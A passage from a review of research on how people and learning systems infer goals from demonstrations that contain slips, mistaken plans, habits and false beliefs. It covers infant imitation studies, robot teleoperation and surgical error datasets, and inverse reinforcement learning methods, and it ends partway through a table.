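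Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002), in *Infants' Behavioral Reenactment of "Failed Attempts"*, proposed a simpler explanation. An infant who sees beads dangle against the rim of a cup can see that they might go in it, whatever the adult intends. They repeated the experiment with copies of the toys and added two conditions without a failed attempt. In one, a screen hid the adult while he worked, so the infants saw each toy only before and after. In the other, he held the toy's parts close together for ten seconds and then put them back. The table shows how often infants performed the act within 20 seconds, with ten infants in each group.

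| What the infants saw | Meltzoff, 18 months | Huang and colleagues, 19 months | Huang and colleagues, 17 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| The completed act | 76% | 76% | 70% |
| Failed attempts | 80% | 54% | 44% |
| The toy before and after | not tested | 48% | 39% |
| The parts held close together | not tested | not tested | 48% |
| Other handling of the toy | 20% | 25% | not tested |
| No demonstration | 24% | not tested | not tested |

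Infants who had seen failed attempts did not do reliably better than those who had seen the toy before and after, or the parts held together. The groups differed more in what they did first. Among the 19-month-olds, the first action was correct in 60% of trials after they saw a completed act, but in only 32% after they saw failed attempts. An infant who understood what the adult wanted would have no obvious reason to try something else first.

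These results weaken Meltzoff's interpretation without establishing the alternative. Groups of ten are too small to show that two conditions are equally effective, and the 48% in the before-and-after group was not reliably higher than the 25% in the handling group. Huang and colleagues summarise a study by Bellagamba and Tomasello (1999) that confirmed the original finding at 18 months. Infants in that study who saw only the finished toy performed fewer of the acts than those who saw failed attempts. Twelve-month-olds seldom completed an act they had seen fail.

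If Huang and colleagues are right, the infants' success is weak evidence about error models. The infants would have guessed the adult's goal mostly from what they already thought beads and cups were good for, with little need to interpret the error.

Carpenter, Akhtar and Tomasello (1998), in *Fourteen- to 18-month-old infants differentially imitate intentional and accidental actions*, tested whether infants leave out errors when they copy. An adult performed two-step actions on toys, and each sequence made something interesting happen. She said "There!" after some actions to mark them as intended, and "Woops!" after others to mark them as accidental. The 20 infants copied almost twice as many of the intended actions as the accidental ones. An imitation learner similarly needs to avoid copying slips, but the infants had spoken labels to help them, which a record of joint angles or GPS positions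 lacks.

Infants find the task harder with less explicit labels. *Infants show stability of goal-directed imitation* (Sakkalou, Ellis-Davies and colleagues, 2013) replaced the English words with Greek ones the infants didn't know, so that only tone of voice distinguished an intended action from an accident. Over eight trials, 37 infants aged 14 months copied an average of 5.4 intended actions and 5.1 accidental ones, not a reliable difference. An earlier study by two of the same researchers found that infants as a group didn't use tone alone to tell the two apart until 16 months.

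Some of the 14-month-olds did copy selectively, and they tended to be the ones who had done so a month earlier on a different task (a correlation of 0.46). In that task, an adult made a toy animal hop along a board. Selective infants copied where the animal ended up if that was a house or tower, and copied the hopping if the board was bare. Sakkalou and colleagues see the correlation as evidence that infants have a general ability to infer goals, rather than only learning what particular objects can do. However, ten of the 37 infants produced none of the scored behaviours in the earlier task and counted as unselective, so the correlation may partly reflect how willing the infants were to join in.

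*Using perspective taking to learn from ambiguous demonstrations* (Breazeal, Berlin and colleagues, 2006) cites Meltzoff's study of infants as an example for a robot that learns from flawed teaching. However, the teaching in this paper is flawed because the teacher's view is blocked, which leads to mistakes instead of slips.

### A model with three sources of error

Alanqary and colleagues tested adults on both kinds of error. They asked whether people's judgements about a character's goal fit a model with several distinct sources of error better than a model with uniform noise. In their model, a person can go wrong by confusing her goal with a similar one, by planning too short a distance ahead, or by taking an action she didn't plan. At each step $t$, the model draws the following in turn:

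$$
\begin{aligned}
g_t &\sim P(g_t \mid g_{t-1}, g_0) && \text{the goal she is acting on}\\
p_t &\sim P(p_t \mid s_{t-1}, p_{t-1}, g_{t-1}) && \text{her plan}\\
a_t &\sim P(a_t \mid s_t, p_t) && \text{her action}
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $g_0$ is the goal she started with, which the observer is trying to infer, and $\sim$ means "is drawn at random from".

At each step, she has a fixed probability of goal confusion. If she wants to spell "pear", she may start working towards the same letters in another order. Once confused, she has the same probability at each step of returning to the original goal. The second source, limited planning, works as in Sequential Inverse Plan Search, the algorithm of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues. Its search is noisy, so it doesn't always explore the most promising option first. The third source is slips, which she makes at a constant rate, as in the simplest two-level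 model.

Goal confusion can be either a slip or a mistake. Someone who believes that "pear" is spelled "paer" has a mistaken plan, whereas someone who knows the spelling but jumbles the letters has slipped. The model doesn't separate these cases, and in both the confusion lasts until the person corrects it, so it can produce several related errors, as a false belief would.

### The two experiments

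The first experiment used the gem maze, with its locked doors and single-use keys. Alanqary and colleagues designed 16 trajectories, or paths through the maze, in four sets. In one set, the character takes the best route. In another, she takes a few false steps and corrects herself. In a third, she sets off without the keys she needs and has to go back for them. In the last, she uses up every key she can get and can no longer reach the gem she wants. The researchers left goal confusion out of the model for this experiment because the goals were too simple to confuse.

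Participants watched each trajectory as an animation that paused at chosen points, and at each pause they picked the gem or gems they thought most likely to be the goal. If they picked two, each counted as 50%. Their pay increased with the probability they gave to the true goal. The analysis excludes two of the 20 people recruited because they failed the comprehension questions or scored too few points.

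In the second experiment, a character stacks lettered blocks to spell a word that reads from the top down. Participants knew the five possible words in advance. There were again 16 trajectories in four sets. In one set she makes no errors, and in another she misspells the word before correcting it. In a third, she plans badly and puts a block on top of one she will need later. In the last, she drops a block in the wrong place or picks up the block next to the one she wanted. Each participant saw ten trajectories, and the analysis covers 27 of the 32 people recruited.

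To see which sources of error mattered, Alanqary and colleagues compared the full model with versions that each lacked one source, and with a Boltzmann model. They ran each model on the same trajectories and chose the settings that best matched the participants' average judgements. The full model had the highest correlation with those judgements in both tasks, about 0.87 in the maze and 0.86 with the blocks, where 1 is a perfect linear match. They used the same judgements to choose the settings and to test the models, which could have given a more flexible model an unfair advantage. So they also compared the models across all the settings they had tried, and the full model was still ahead for nearly all of them.

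Leaving a source of error out of a model can raise its best-fitting slip rate. In the block task, the full model fitted best with a slip rate of 5%, but removing either limited planning or goal confusion raised the best rate to 20%, probably because slips then had to account for other kinds of error as well. In the maze, removing limited planning left the best rate at 5%.

The Boltzmann model fit best with very different amounts of noise in the two tasks. Each extra step that an action adds to the plan makes the action only 12% less likely relative to the best one in the maze, but 86% less likely in the block task. The full model fit best with the same slip rate and the same spread of planning budgets in both tasks, although the noise in its search differed. This modestly favours separate error sources, since a learner's settings would ideally carry over from one task to another. But Alanqary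 and colleagues tried only a few values of each setting, so the true best values could differ more than these results suggest.

### A locked gem and a misspelled pear

In one maze trajectory, the character wants the red gem, which is behind two doors. She should collect two more keys first, but she uses her only key on the first door and gets stuck at the second. Participants identified the red gem as her goal as soon as she unlocked the first door, although they could see that she would never reach it. The full model did the same. The Boltzmann model instead lowered the probability of red at that moment and raised that of yellow, the only gem she could still reach without a key.

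Opening that door is a serious mistake for someone who wants the red gem, so the Boltzmann model treats it as improbable. The full model allows for someone who hasn't thought about the second door and therefore thinks opening the first brings them closer to the gem.

In the block task, the character wants to spell "pear" but stacks "paer". Participants settled on "pear" once all four letters were in the tower, before she had corrected anything, and they remained confident when she took the tower apart to fix it. The full model's inferences again matched theirs, while the Boltzmann model gave more probability to words such as "reap". "Reap" is "paer" backwards, so she can spell it in four moves by taking blocks from the top of the old tower and stacking them in a new one. Spelling "pear" takes six moves because she has to clear three blocks off the "r" before she can rebuild. A model based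 only on the number of moves remaining therefore gives "reap" a higher probability, even though someone who wanted "reap" would have had no good reason to build "paer".

### Where simpler models did as well

In the maze, when the only errors were a few slips, the full model fitted participants' judgements slightly worse than the Boltzmann model and the version without limited planning. Those two fitted much worse when the plan itself was mistaken. The version without slips had the opposite weakness and fitted badly when the errors were slips.

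In the block task, some simpler models slightly outperformed the full one on both planning errors and slips. The Boltzmann model correlated highly with people's judgements even when the character had planned badly. Alanqary and colleagues suggest that this was because the character needed to undo only one or two actions, few enough to look like noise, which fits the earlier calculation on run length. The full model's overall lead in this task therefore comes mostly from the misspellings. The version without slips did worst in this task, so slips were the source of error that the model most needed to include.

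Participants were also poor at saying what had gone wrong. Alanqary and colleagues asked participants, after each of the last two trajectories they saw, whether the character had made a mistake and, if so, what it was. Nobody reported a mistake when there was none, and participants noticed actual mistakes 81% of the time in the maze and 70% in the block task. But in the block task they correctly identified action mistakes only 20% of the time. That 20% is based on few answers, and some people had forgotten the details by the time they had to describe them.

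Alanqary and colleagues conclude that people intuitively distinguish errors at different levels and can infer the goal correctly without consciously recognising an error. This may be right, but people could also reach the same answers without an error model. "Paer" looks more like "pear" than like "reap" because it starts and ends with the same letters as "pear", and someone who walks up to the door in front of the red gem is plainly heading for the red gem. A participant could use such shortcuts to answer correctly in both cases without thinking about keys, planning or slips. The experiments didn't include a model based on these shortcuts, so they show that the full model predicts people's judgements better than the alternatives tested, but not that people reason the same way.

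### Agreeing with observers and being right

A correlation of 0.87 measures agreement with the average participant, not accuracy about the goal. If observers wrongly believe that a character wants the yellow gem, a model scores well by making the same error. Paying participants for accuracy brings the two measures closer, but Alanqary and colleagues compared the models only on agreement. Averaging also hides differences between people. If half the participants are sure of red and half are sure of yellow, the average is the same as if everyone were undecided.

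The researchers designed the trajectories themselves rather than recording people trying to get a gem or spell a word. The "true goal" is the one they had in mind for each trajectory, and the errors are of the kinds that the model contains. This was a sensible way to test whether observers can infer goals despite such errors, because real behaviour might have included few clear examples. But it doesn't show how often real people confuse goals, plan too little or slip. A learner watching real demonstrators might face mostly brief slips, for which the Boltzmann model did at least as well, or errors that the full model doesn't cover, such as false beliefs about how doors work.

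### Allowing for habit

In the model of Alanqary and colleagues, a person who slips is equally likely to take any of the other actions. But real slips often follow a habit, and people seem to know this about one another. In *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (2016), Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues asked participants about a man who has just started a new job. He knows that the door knob of his new office works when turned clockwise but gets stuck when turned counter-clockwise. Participants predicted which way he would turn it, on a scale from 0 (definitely counter-clockwise) to 100 (definitely clockwise).

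Participants' average answer was 83 if the man's door knobs at home turned clockwise and 41 if they turned the other way, so in the second case they thought him slightly more likely than not to jam the door, even though he knew about the fault. They also considered his state of mind. When he had the wrong habit, the average was 33 if he was rushing to a meeting and turned the knob at once, but 64 if he had plenty of time and hesitated first. In another version, participants thought he was more likely to turn the knob the wrong way if he was preoccupied with a meeting with his boss, which matches Reason's account of habit slips.

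Another 41 people learned that the man had turned the knob counter-clockwise and trapped a colleague in the office for the day. Gershman and colleagues asked them to choose an explanation, once for each kind of door knob at home.

| Explanation chosen | Home knobs turn counter-clockwise | Home knobs turn clockwise |
|---|---|---|
| He was used to turning knobs this way | 32 | 9 |
| It was an accident | 8 | 27 |
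| He wanted to trap his colleague | 1 | 5 |

This report counts both habit and accident as slips, so participants were distinguishing between causes of slips. The last row is about the man's goal. One person inferred that he was hostile when a habit could explain the error, compared with five when no habit could. A participant in a related condition wrote that "It almost had to be a deliberate effort". A difference of four people is too small to prove much, but it is in the direction that Bayesian inference predicts, as with the driver who takes the familiar road home. Most of the other questions asked people to predict an action or assign blame, so they are less direct evidence about how people infer goals.

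People considered habit much less readily when they judged someone's route home. Gershman and colleagues showed 264 people a map on which a commuter took the shortest way home either two or eight times before a new shortcut opened. Of those who saw two trips, 94% predicted that the commuter would take the shortcut, as did 86% of those who saw eight. After learning that the commuter had stayed on the old route, 43% of the two-trip group and 57% of the eight-trip group mentioned habit or routine in their explanations.

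In a follow-up, Gershman and colleagues told 51 people that a commuter might miss the shortcut if he had formed a habit. Their estimates of the chance that he would miss it rose with the number of days he had commuted, from about 30% after five days to a plateau of around 50%. When 33 other people answered the same questions without any mention of habit, their estimates hardly changed with the number of days. People evidently have the concept of habit but don't always apply it unprompted.

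People may also attribute actions to habit too rarely. In a study of virtual mazes cited by Gershman and colleagues, who did not measure how real commuters behave, most people overlooked half of the shortcuts that became available after nine repetitions. Suppose a commuter either wants to get home quickly or likes her old route for its own sake, and an observer considers both equally likely. People in the first route experiment put the chance that a commuter would stay on the old route after eight trips at about 15%. If the observer uses that estimate for a hurried commuter, and assumes that one who likes the route always takes it, then after seeing her ignore the shortcut, the observer will put the odds that she likes the route at about 7 to 1. If half of hurried commuters in fact stay on the old route out of habit, the odds should be only 2 to 1. A machine tuned to agree with human observers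 would learn the same error.

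## What goes wrong in real robot demonstrations

Unlike the characters in those experiments, whose errors researchers designed, people who steer a robot arm make their own errors while coping with an unfamiliar controller as well as the task. Recordings show how often and where these demonstrators depart from an efficient course, but it is much harder to tell from them whether someone slipped or had the wrong plan.

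### Forty passers-by and an ice cream

Yu, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Progress Did I Make?*, set up a robot arm in the lobby of a university building and asked 40 passers-by to use it to put a topping on an ice cream. They excluded anyone familiar with robots. Each participant used a game controller to steer the arm to one of four jars on a shelf, grip the jar, carry it to the ice cream and pour. Participants had up to three minutes to practise and then one attempt at the task.

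Fang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstration Sidetracks*, later replayed all 40 recordings in a simulator and labelled four kinds of inefficient behaviour:

- exploration: movements in several directions that have nothing to do with completing the task, often near the start
- mistake: a run of movements of one kind that doesn't help with the task, or harms it
- alignment: back-and-forth movements that leave the arm closer to the target object
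- pause: at least a second with no input from the controller

A script marked the pauses, and two robotics experts labelled everything else. A third expert checked their work, and the analysis kept only the behaviours that appeared in both sets of labels.

Participants averaged about 14.5 of these episodes each, though the number varied widely. The episodes took up about 48% of the recorded time, and 62.5% of the demonstrations contained at least three of the four kinds. Even so, 33 of the 40 participants succeeded. Yu and colleagues had counted 34 successes and six failures. Three of those six participants dropped the jar on the way to the ice cream, and two never gripped it properly.

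### Why random noise is a poor description

Researchers often test imitation learning on expert recordings with random actions mixed in, on the assumption that departures from the best action are rare and unrelated to the task. In these demonstrations, 48% of steps were off course, which is hard to call rare. The off-course episodes also lasted too long to be independent errors. The system recorded the arm five times a second, so the average demonstration, at about 84 seconds, had about 420 steps. If each step had an independent 48% chance of going off course, a demonstration would contain about 105 separate episodes averaging 0.4 seconds. The real ones contained about 14.5 episodes averaging nearly three seconds. Part of the gap arises because the coding rules counted a pause only if it lasted at least a second, but this is unlikely to explain all of it.

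Fang and colleagues also report that the episodes cluster around changes of phase in the task. They divided the task into seven phases, such as approaching the jar and lifting it, and found that 59% of mistakes, 52% of explorations and 38% of pauses happened within four seconds of a change. They suggest that a new subtask brings a new immediate goal and a different way of using the controls.

These percentages are weaker evidence than they look, because the paper doesn't compare them with chance. It also describes the window around each phase change in two ways, which lead to different conclusions. Seven phases have six changes between them. If the window extends four seconds on either side of each change, the six windows cover up to 48 of the 84 seconds, so about 57% of episodes scattered at random would fall inside them. In that case the mistakes show no real clustering, and the pauses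 occur near changes less often than chance would predict. If the window is four seconds wide in total, the windows cover only 29% of the time, and mistakes and explorations fall inside them about twice as often as chance would predict.

The evidence on location has a similar problem. Of the alignment episodes, 73% started and ended within 10 centimetres of a jar or the ice cream cup. But the coders counted a movement as alignment only if it brought the arm closer to its target, and people have to spend a lot of time near the objects anyway.

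Yu and colleagues also made a simpler, more convincing observation. Fourteen participants gently shook the jar after gripping it, apparently to test whether it was secure, and 17 first poured out a little of the topping to see whether the jar was in the right place. Noise unrelated to the task would not make 14 people shake the jar just when shaking it could show whether it was secure.

### What the four labels leave open

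The coders worked from replays and didn't interview the participants. If someone moves the arm left for two seconds when the jar is on the right, she may have pushed the stick the wrong way by accident, which is a slip. She may also believe that this stick moves the arm right, or misjudge where the jar is from where she stands, and both of those are mistaken plans. Under this scheme, the coders would label all three cases "mistake".

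The length of a run of errors doesn't show whether the cause was a slip or a mistaken plan, either. A two-second slip of the thumb fills ten consecutive steps of the recording, so the earlier run-length calculation would wrongly indicate a mistaken plan. A learner has to count decisions instead of time steps, but the recording doesn't mark where one decision ends and the next begins.

Many of the other episodes may not be errors. Someone who stops for a second may be working out which stick to use next, and someone who nudges the arm back and forth beside a jar may be compensating for poor depth perception. *Perfect Demo Makes Poor Teacher* (2026) recommends that operators slow down near contact, make small corrections and sometimes approach slightly off target before recovering, because this shows a robot how to correct itself. By contrast, *EgoErrorVQA* (2026), a test of whether AI systems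 can recognise errors in first-person video, counts abnormally slow movements as errors.

Treating alignment as noise would also discard good evidence about the goal. A person who spends several seconds adjusting the gripper beside one of four jars almost certainly wants that jar, but under the constant-error model, a step towards the jar and a step away from it cancel out. The shaking also suggests that she cares about not dropping it.

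The controller shaped the demonstrations. While the arm was moving, participants used only one of its seven controls in 75% of the recorded steps. Someone who moves the arm 10 centimetres sideways and then 10 centimetres forward covers 20 centimetres, when a diagonal would take about 14. A learner that assumes diagonals are just as easy might infer that the person was avoiding something in the middle. An error model would need to represent what the controls make difficult to avoid misreading this detour, which is neither a slip nor a mistaken plan.

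People can also disagree about what they are supposed to demonstrate. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), 12 participants gave 216 demonstrations, some after being told that the robot was uncertain about its distance to a laptop. Some participants took this as a request to show a safe working distance and moved closer than before. Others tried to stay as far away as possible. The average distance hardly changed, so a learner that pooled the demonstrations could wrongly treat two opposite intentions as random variation around one goal.

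### Layman V1.0

The ice cream study has only one demonstration per person. Sojib and Begum (2024), in *Self Supervised Detection of Incorrect Human Demonstrations*, collected many more in Layman V1.0, a dataset they built to test an algorithm that filters out flawed demonstrations. They report 1,200 demonstrations from 15 people with no experience of robotics, though their per-person numbers add up to 1,100. The participants, aged 18 to 30, steered the robot by tilting a phone and moving a slider on its screen. Twelve gave 25 demonstrations of each of three simulated tasks, including lifting a block and moving a can. Five gave 20 demonstrations of each of two tasks on a real robot, closing a drawer and moving a spoon from a holder to a coffee cup.

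Sojib and Begum sort the flawed demonstrations into three types:

| Type | Definition | Example with the spoon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person struggles with the controls but completes the task | Knocks the holder out of place, then gets the spoon into the cup |
| 2 | The person fails, either after struggling or at the end of a mostly good attempt | Knocks the holder out of place and doesn't get the spoon into the cup |
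| 3 | The person fails on purpose | Picks up the spoon efficiently and throws it on the table |

Types 1 and 2 occurred naturally, but they differ mainly in outcome. The same knock against the holder can belong to either type, and it could come from a clumsy movement or from a wrong belief about how the phone's tilt moves the arm. Type 3 demonstrations came mostly from the first author, who acted as the expert, though some came from participants on the real robot. Someone who deliberately throws a spoon on the table has made neither a slip nor a mistake, and a learner that inferred "wants the spoon on the table" would be right about what that person was trying to do at that moment.

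The paper's experiments use fixed mixtures, typically 20% flawed and 80% expert demonstrations, so those proportions aren't estimates of how often beginners go wrong. Unlike in the ice cream study, each person in the dataset repeated each task 20 or 25 times, so researchers could check whether someone makes the same error repeatedly, as we would expect if they held a false belief, or only occasionally.

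### Surgeons with two kinds of error label

The closest labels to slips and mistaken plans come from surgical training. Hutchinson, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of Executional and Procedural Errors in Dry-lab Robotic Surgery Experiments*, studied recordings of eight surgeons of varying skill who used a surgical robot to stitch fabric and pass a needle through rings. They divided each recording into gestures, such as positioning the needle. An executional error is a failure within a gesture, such as dropping the needle or needing several attempts. A procedural error is a sequence of gestures that departs from the accepted order.

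Hutchinson and colleagues found executional errors in 345 of 750 stitching gestures (46%) and 159 of 513 needle-passing gestures (31%). Procedural errors appeared in 33 of 67 recordings. Surgeons who called themselves experts made procedural errors in 12 of 19 recordings, compared with 14 of 30 for novices. One would expect experts to make few errors of either kind if executional errors were slips and procedural errors were mistaken plans. One expert regularly used a harmless transition between gestures that nobody else used. The researchers conclude that some of these "errors" are personal style, and that the novices' errors were more random.

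The executional label also covers different kinds of error. When surgeons pulled the thread through with the left hand while stitching, the instrument went out of view in 120 of 163 cases, which is too often for slips to be a likely explanation. The surgeons couldn't move the camera during these trials, but a different technique would have kept the instrument in view. The cause could therefore be a poor plan, a reasonable response to the fixed camera or a lack of skill.

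### Cooking and assembly on video

Researchers train error-detection systems on larger collections of labelled errors, which come from videos of people cooking or assembling things. The people in these videos use their own hands, so they don't face the difficulties of controlling a robot, but many of their errors are staged.

*Assembly101* (Sener, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2022) recorded spontaneous errors as 53 adults took toy vehicles apart and put them back together with only a picture of the finished toy as a guide. Annotators marked 15.9% of the assembly steps as mistakes, 6.7% as corrections and the rest as correct. In a typical case, someone attaches the cabin before the interior, finds that the interior no longer fits, and has to take the cabin off again. This is a mistaken plan, because the person didn't look far enough ahead.

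*Every Mistake Counts in Assembly* (2023) divides the mistakes in these recordings further. It lists 153 ordinary errors of order and 46 "accumulated" errors that followed from an earlier one. Models with one source of error leave out this kind of dependence. The paper also lists 371 cases in which someone removed a part that was already in the right place. Perhaps many of these people wrongly believed they had made an error. This makes it harder to use corrections as a sign of slips, because people also correct mistaken plans and sometimes "correct" steps that were right.

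In *CaptainCook4D* (2023), Peddi, Arya and colleagues made 384 recordings of eight people following 24 recipes in real kitchens. Their labels cover errors of preparation, measurement, technique, timing and temperature, as well as missing steps and steps in the wrong order. Participants made most of these errors on request, either by following a script with errors written into it, writing their own script, or improvising errors as they cooked. The other errors were accidental. In one recording of cucumber raita, the participant made three errors deliberately and also forgot to peel the cucumber.

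Forgetting to peel the cucumber is a lapse. If a script had told the participant to leave it unpeeled, the recording might look the same, but she would have carried out her plan perfectly. Scripted errors are useful for training a system to notice an unpeeled cucumber, but they can't show how often people forget to peel one or what else they do when they forget.

In *EgoOops* (Haneji, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024), four graduate students followed written instructions for tasks such as wiring a circuit and making a cardboard box. In 25 videos they made errors on purpose, and in another 25 they tried to avoid errors but still made some. The annotators labelled 95 errors: 24 cases of picking up the wrong object and putting it back, 21 of doing a step in the wrong way, 20 of using the wrong object, 11 accidents, 7 corrections and 12 others. They didn't label skipped or reordered steps. Picking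 up the wrong object and putting it back looks like a slip caught in time, and accidents are mostly slips by definition, so about a third of the labels fit the slip category fairly well. However, the counts combine deliberate errors with unintended ones.

EgoPER, a dataset of five simple recipes including tea and coffee, uses the labels "slip", "omission", "addition", "modification" and "correction". Loginova and Keller (2026), in *How to Correctly Make Mistakes*, compared it with CaptainCook4D, EgoOops and Assembly101. They took 25 videos from each dataset, all with at least one labelled error, and asked five people whether each error mattered, meaning that it would spoil the outcome, block a later step or leave something in the wrong state if nobody fixed it. The raters judged that 74% of the labelled errors mattered in CaptainCook4D, 72% in EgoOops, 65% in Assembly101 and 51% in EgoPER.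 The rest were mostly acceptable variations, so a learner trained on these labels would learn to discount some good behaviour.

The table shows how the labels correspond to slips and mistakes.

| Existing label | Closest category | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong object picked up and released; accident | Slip | Acting on request |
| Missing step | Lapse | Not knowing the step is needed; following a script |
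| Wrong order | Mistake | Losing one's place; following a script |
| Wrong object, quantity, time or temperature | Slip or mistake | Deliberate change to the recipe |
| Correction | Neither | Follows slips, mistakes and correct steps |
| Executional error in surgery | Slip | Lack of skill; fixed camera |
| Procedural error in surgery | Lapse or mistake | Personal style |

### What a better dataset would record

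To separate slips from mistakes, researchers would need to record what the demonstrator intended and believed. Yu and colleagues came close when they showed participants a replay of their own demonstration, stopped it ten times, and asked them to rate their progress and performance. At each stop they could also have asked, "Did you mean to move the arm that way?" and "What did you expect to happen?" People sometimes invent reasons afterwards, so it would also help to ask for their plan before they start. A short quiz on the controls would reveal false beliefs, such as thinking that the left stick raises the arm.

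Researchers should record every controller input, much more often than five times a second. A quick push in the wrong direction followed by an immediate reversal suggests a slip, but it could happen between two recordings of the arm's position and be missed. Researchers should also keep failed attempts, mark scripted errors separately and ask each person for several demonstrations.

Researchers could then test the labels by letting participants make a few attempts and explaining the controls to a randomly chosen half of them. Errors caused by false beliefs about the controls should become much rarer in that half, while slips should fall about as much as they do in the other half, which only practises. The test would be imperfect because understanding a task can also reduce slips, as it did for the people who assembled electrical circuits. But if the errors labelled as mistakes fell no more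 than those labelled as slips, researchers would have good reason to doubt the labels.

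## Reward inference with models of specific errors

A recording seldom shows whether an error was a slip or a mistake, so researchers who test reward inference usually simulate the demonstrator. This lets them choose the demonstrator's goal and type of error, then check whether the learner recovers the goal. But simulated errors may not resemble real ones, and researchers often specify in advance what kind of error the learner should look for. An improvement over a uniform-noise model is therefore more convincing when real people gave the demonstrations and the researchers gave the learner little information about the errors.

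### Rare, large slips

Most methods trust all of a demonstrator's actions equally, but *Robust Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Behavior Noise* (Zheng, Liu and Ni, 2014) estimates the reliability of each action. It assumes that the noise is sparse, so most actions are sound and a few are not. The prior for reliability is a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a bell curve, so it makes large deviations rare without practically ruling them out. The algorithm alternates between estimating which actions are unreliable and re-estimating the reward while giving those actions less weight.

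The method learned significantly more accurately than earlier methods on synthetic data and on real vehicle routes that contained noticeable errors. The synthetic data are better evidence of how well it infers goals, because nobody knows what the real drivers wanted.

Sparse noise describes a driver who takes one wild turn in a month, but not the commuter who took the slower route A on 19 mornings out of 20 because she believed it was quicker. A learner that assumes errors are rare would probably discard the one morning she took the route that served her goal.

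### False beliefs and temptation

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) built a learner that accounts for two kinds of systematic error. The first is a false belief, such as thinking that a closed restaurant is open. The second is time inconsistency, where a person abandons a plan because an immediate reward has become too tempting.

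They model temptation with hyperbolic discounting. In its simplest form, a reward $d$ days away is worth $1/(1+d)$ of its full value. Someone choosing between $100 today and $110 tomorrow values them at $100 and $55, so she takes the $100. If both payments are 30 days further off, she values them at about $3.20 and $3.40 and prefers to wait for the $110, but after those 30 days pass she will switch to the $100.

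In one example from Evans and colleagues, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest path, which passes a donut store, and stops for a donut. They call her naive because she didn't foresee the temptation. Beth has similar preferences but is sophisticated, so she foresees the temptation and takes a longer route that avoids the store. A learner that assumed only random noise would have to treat Alice's change of direction and Beth's detour as accidents.

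Alice's original plan is a mistake because it rests on a false belief about what she will do later. Eating the donut is harder to classify, since she does it on purpose and presumably enjoys it. To call it an error, the learner has to assume that what she wanted from a distance counts for more than what she wanted at the door. This assumption is a value judgement, which the learner can't verify from her behaviour.

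The learner infers preferences, beliefs, discounting and the amount of Boltzmann noise together. In one test, the data showed the same person choosing the donut store twice and the café once, and the learner assigned a 59% probability to her preferring the café. A version that did not model time inconsistency inferred that she preferred donuts and treated the trip to the café as noise. The 59% rose when the researchers lowered the prior probability of high noise. Random noise and temptation are competing explanations for the same trips, so the goal the learner infers depends on its prior for noise.

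A false belief can also explain a person's choices. If there is a closed noodle shop on Beth's route, she may have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was closed. The learner keeps this possibility alongside the others instead of choosing one too early.

The researchers invented these trips and told the learner the map and the possible kinds of error, so the study doesn't measure an improvement in accuracy. Instead, they compared the learner with human judges. In one experiment, 120 people who had already seen two trips to the café rated explanations for Alice's or Beth's route. They rated giving in to temptation and avoiding temptation highest. People therefore find these explanations natural, but the explanations could still be wrong about what someone wants.

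### Learning beliefs first and goals second

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, studied people who misjudge how a system moves. Someone who underestimates how far a car will skid on ice may steer sensibly for the road she imagines and still end up in a ditch. Their method has three steps:

1. The person performs several tasks whose goals the researchers know.
2. The learner searches for beliefs about how the system moves that would make her actions nearly the best ones.
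3. The learner keeps those beliefs fixed and infers her reward function in new tasks.

The false beliefs enter through the value of each action:

$$P(a \mid s) \propto e^{Q(s,a)}, \qquad Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \tilde{T}(\cdot \mid s,a)}\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

Here $\tilde{T}$ gives the probabilities the person assigns to each next situation $s'$, $R$ is the reward, $\gamma$ is the discount rate and $V(s')$ is the value of what follows. An ordinary learner would use the real probabilities in place of $\tilde{T}$. The formula accounts for mistakes through $\tilde{T}$ and for slips through the exponential, which allows for random errors.

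The learner needs several training tasks with different targets. If the person always tries to reach the same square, the learner can explain everything she does with the absurd assumption that she thinks every button leads there. This explanation fails when she presses different buttons for different targets, because she would have no reason to do that if she thought every button led to the same square.

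Reddy and colleagues tested reward inference on a simulated user in a seven-by-seven grid. The user was wrong about what the buttons did. For example, she might press "left" expecting to go left, but move down instead. A standard learner that assumed she knew the controls failed to learn her rewards, but it recovered them accurately once it used her beliefs about the controls, as inferred in the first stage. A method that learned beliefs and rewards together did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method, as expected, because many combinations of goals and errors fit the same behaviour.

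Modelling the user's mistake clearly helped here, but the conditions were favourable. The learner knew the real rules of the grid and the goals of the training tasks. The user's false beliefs also never changed, whereas a real person who kept moving down when she pressed "left" would soon work out why.

Reddy and colleagues also had 12 people play Lunar Lander, the spacecraft game that Hong and colleagues later used. The system estimated where each player expected the craft to go next and chose the action that would take it there, without inferring the player's rewards. Players landed significantly more often and crashed less often with this help. Their average agreement that the system carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a scale from 1 to 7.

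The players' actions best fit a belief that the game ran more slowly than it did. A model trained on each player's own games gave the same result as one trained on earlier players' games, so the players seem to have shared this error. But people who react too slowly would behave much like people who believe the game is slow. The assistance also reduced the craft's speed by 30% on average, which might make landing easier whatever the player believes. The trial therefore shows that the assistance works, but is weaker evidence that the system identified a false belief.

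Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, apply the same idea to people who judge a robot's behaviour instead of demonstrating a task. If someone misunderstands how the robot's world works, her feedback can mislead a learner about what she wants.

### Learning the error from data

Evans and colleagues chose the possible errors in advance, as did Reddy and colleagues. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the error from demonstrations instead. They trained a neural network to imitate how a demonstrator plans, using 7,000 tasks with known rewards. They then used the network to infer the rewards in 1,000 more tasks from the demonstrator's behavior.

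The demonstrators were programs in 14-by-14 mazes, where seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One program planned soundly. Two behaved like Alice and Beth, one giving in to temptation and the other avoiding it. Another looked only a short distance ahead. Of the last two, one was overconfident and the other underconfident about where its moves would take it. Each program also had a second version with Boltzmann noise added to its actions.

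The table shows how much of the maximum reward a system would earn by acting on the inferred rewards. The first figure in each pair is for demonstrators without noise and the second is for noisy ones.

| How the demonstrator planned | Exact planner, assuming near-perfect behaviour | Network, assuming Boltzmann noise | Network, having learned the error |
|---|---|---|---|
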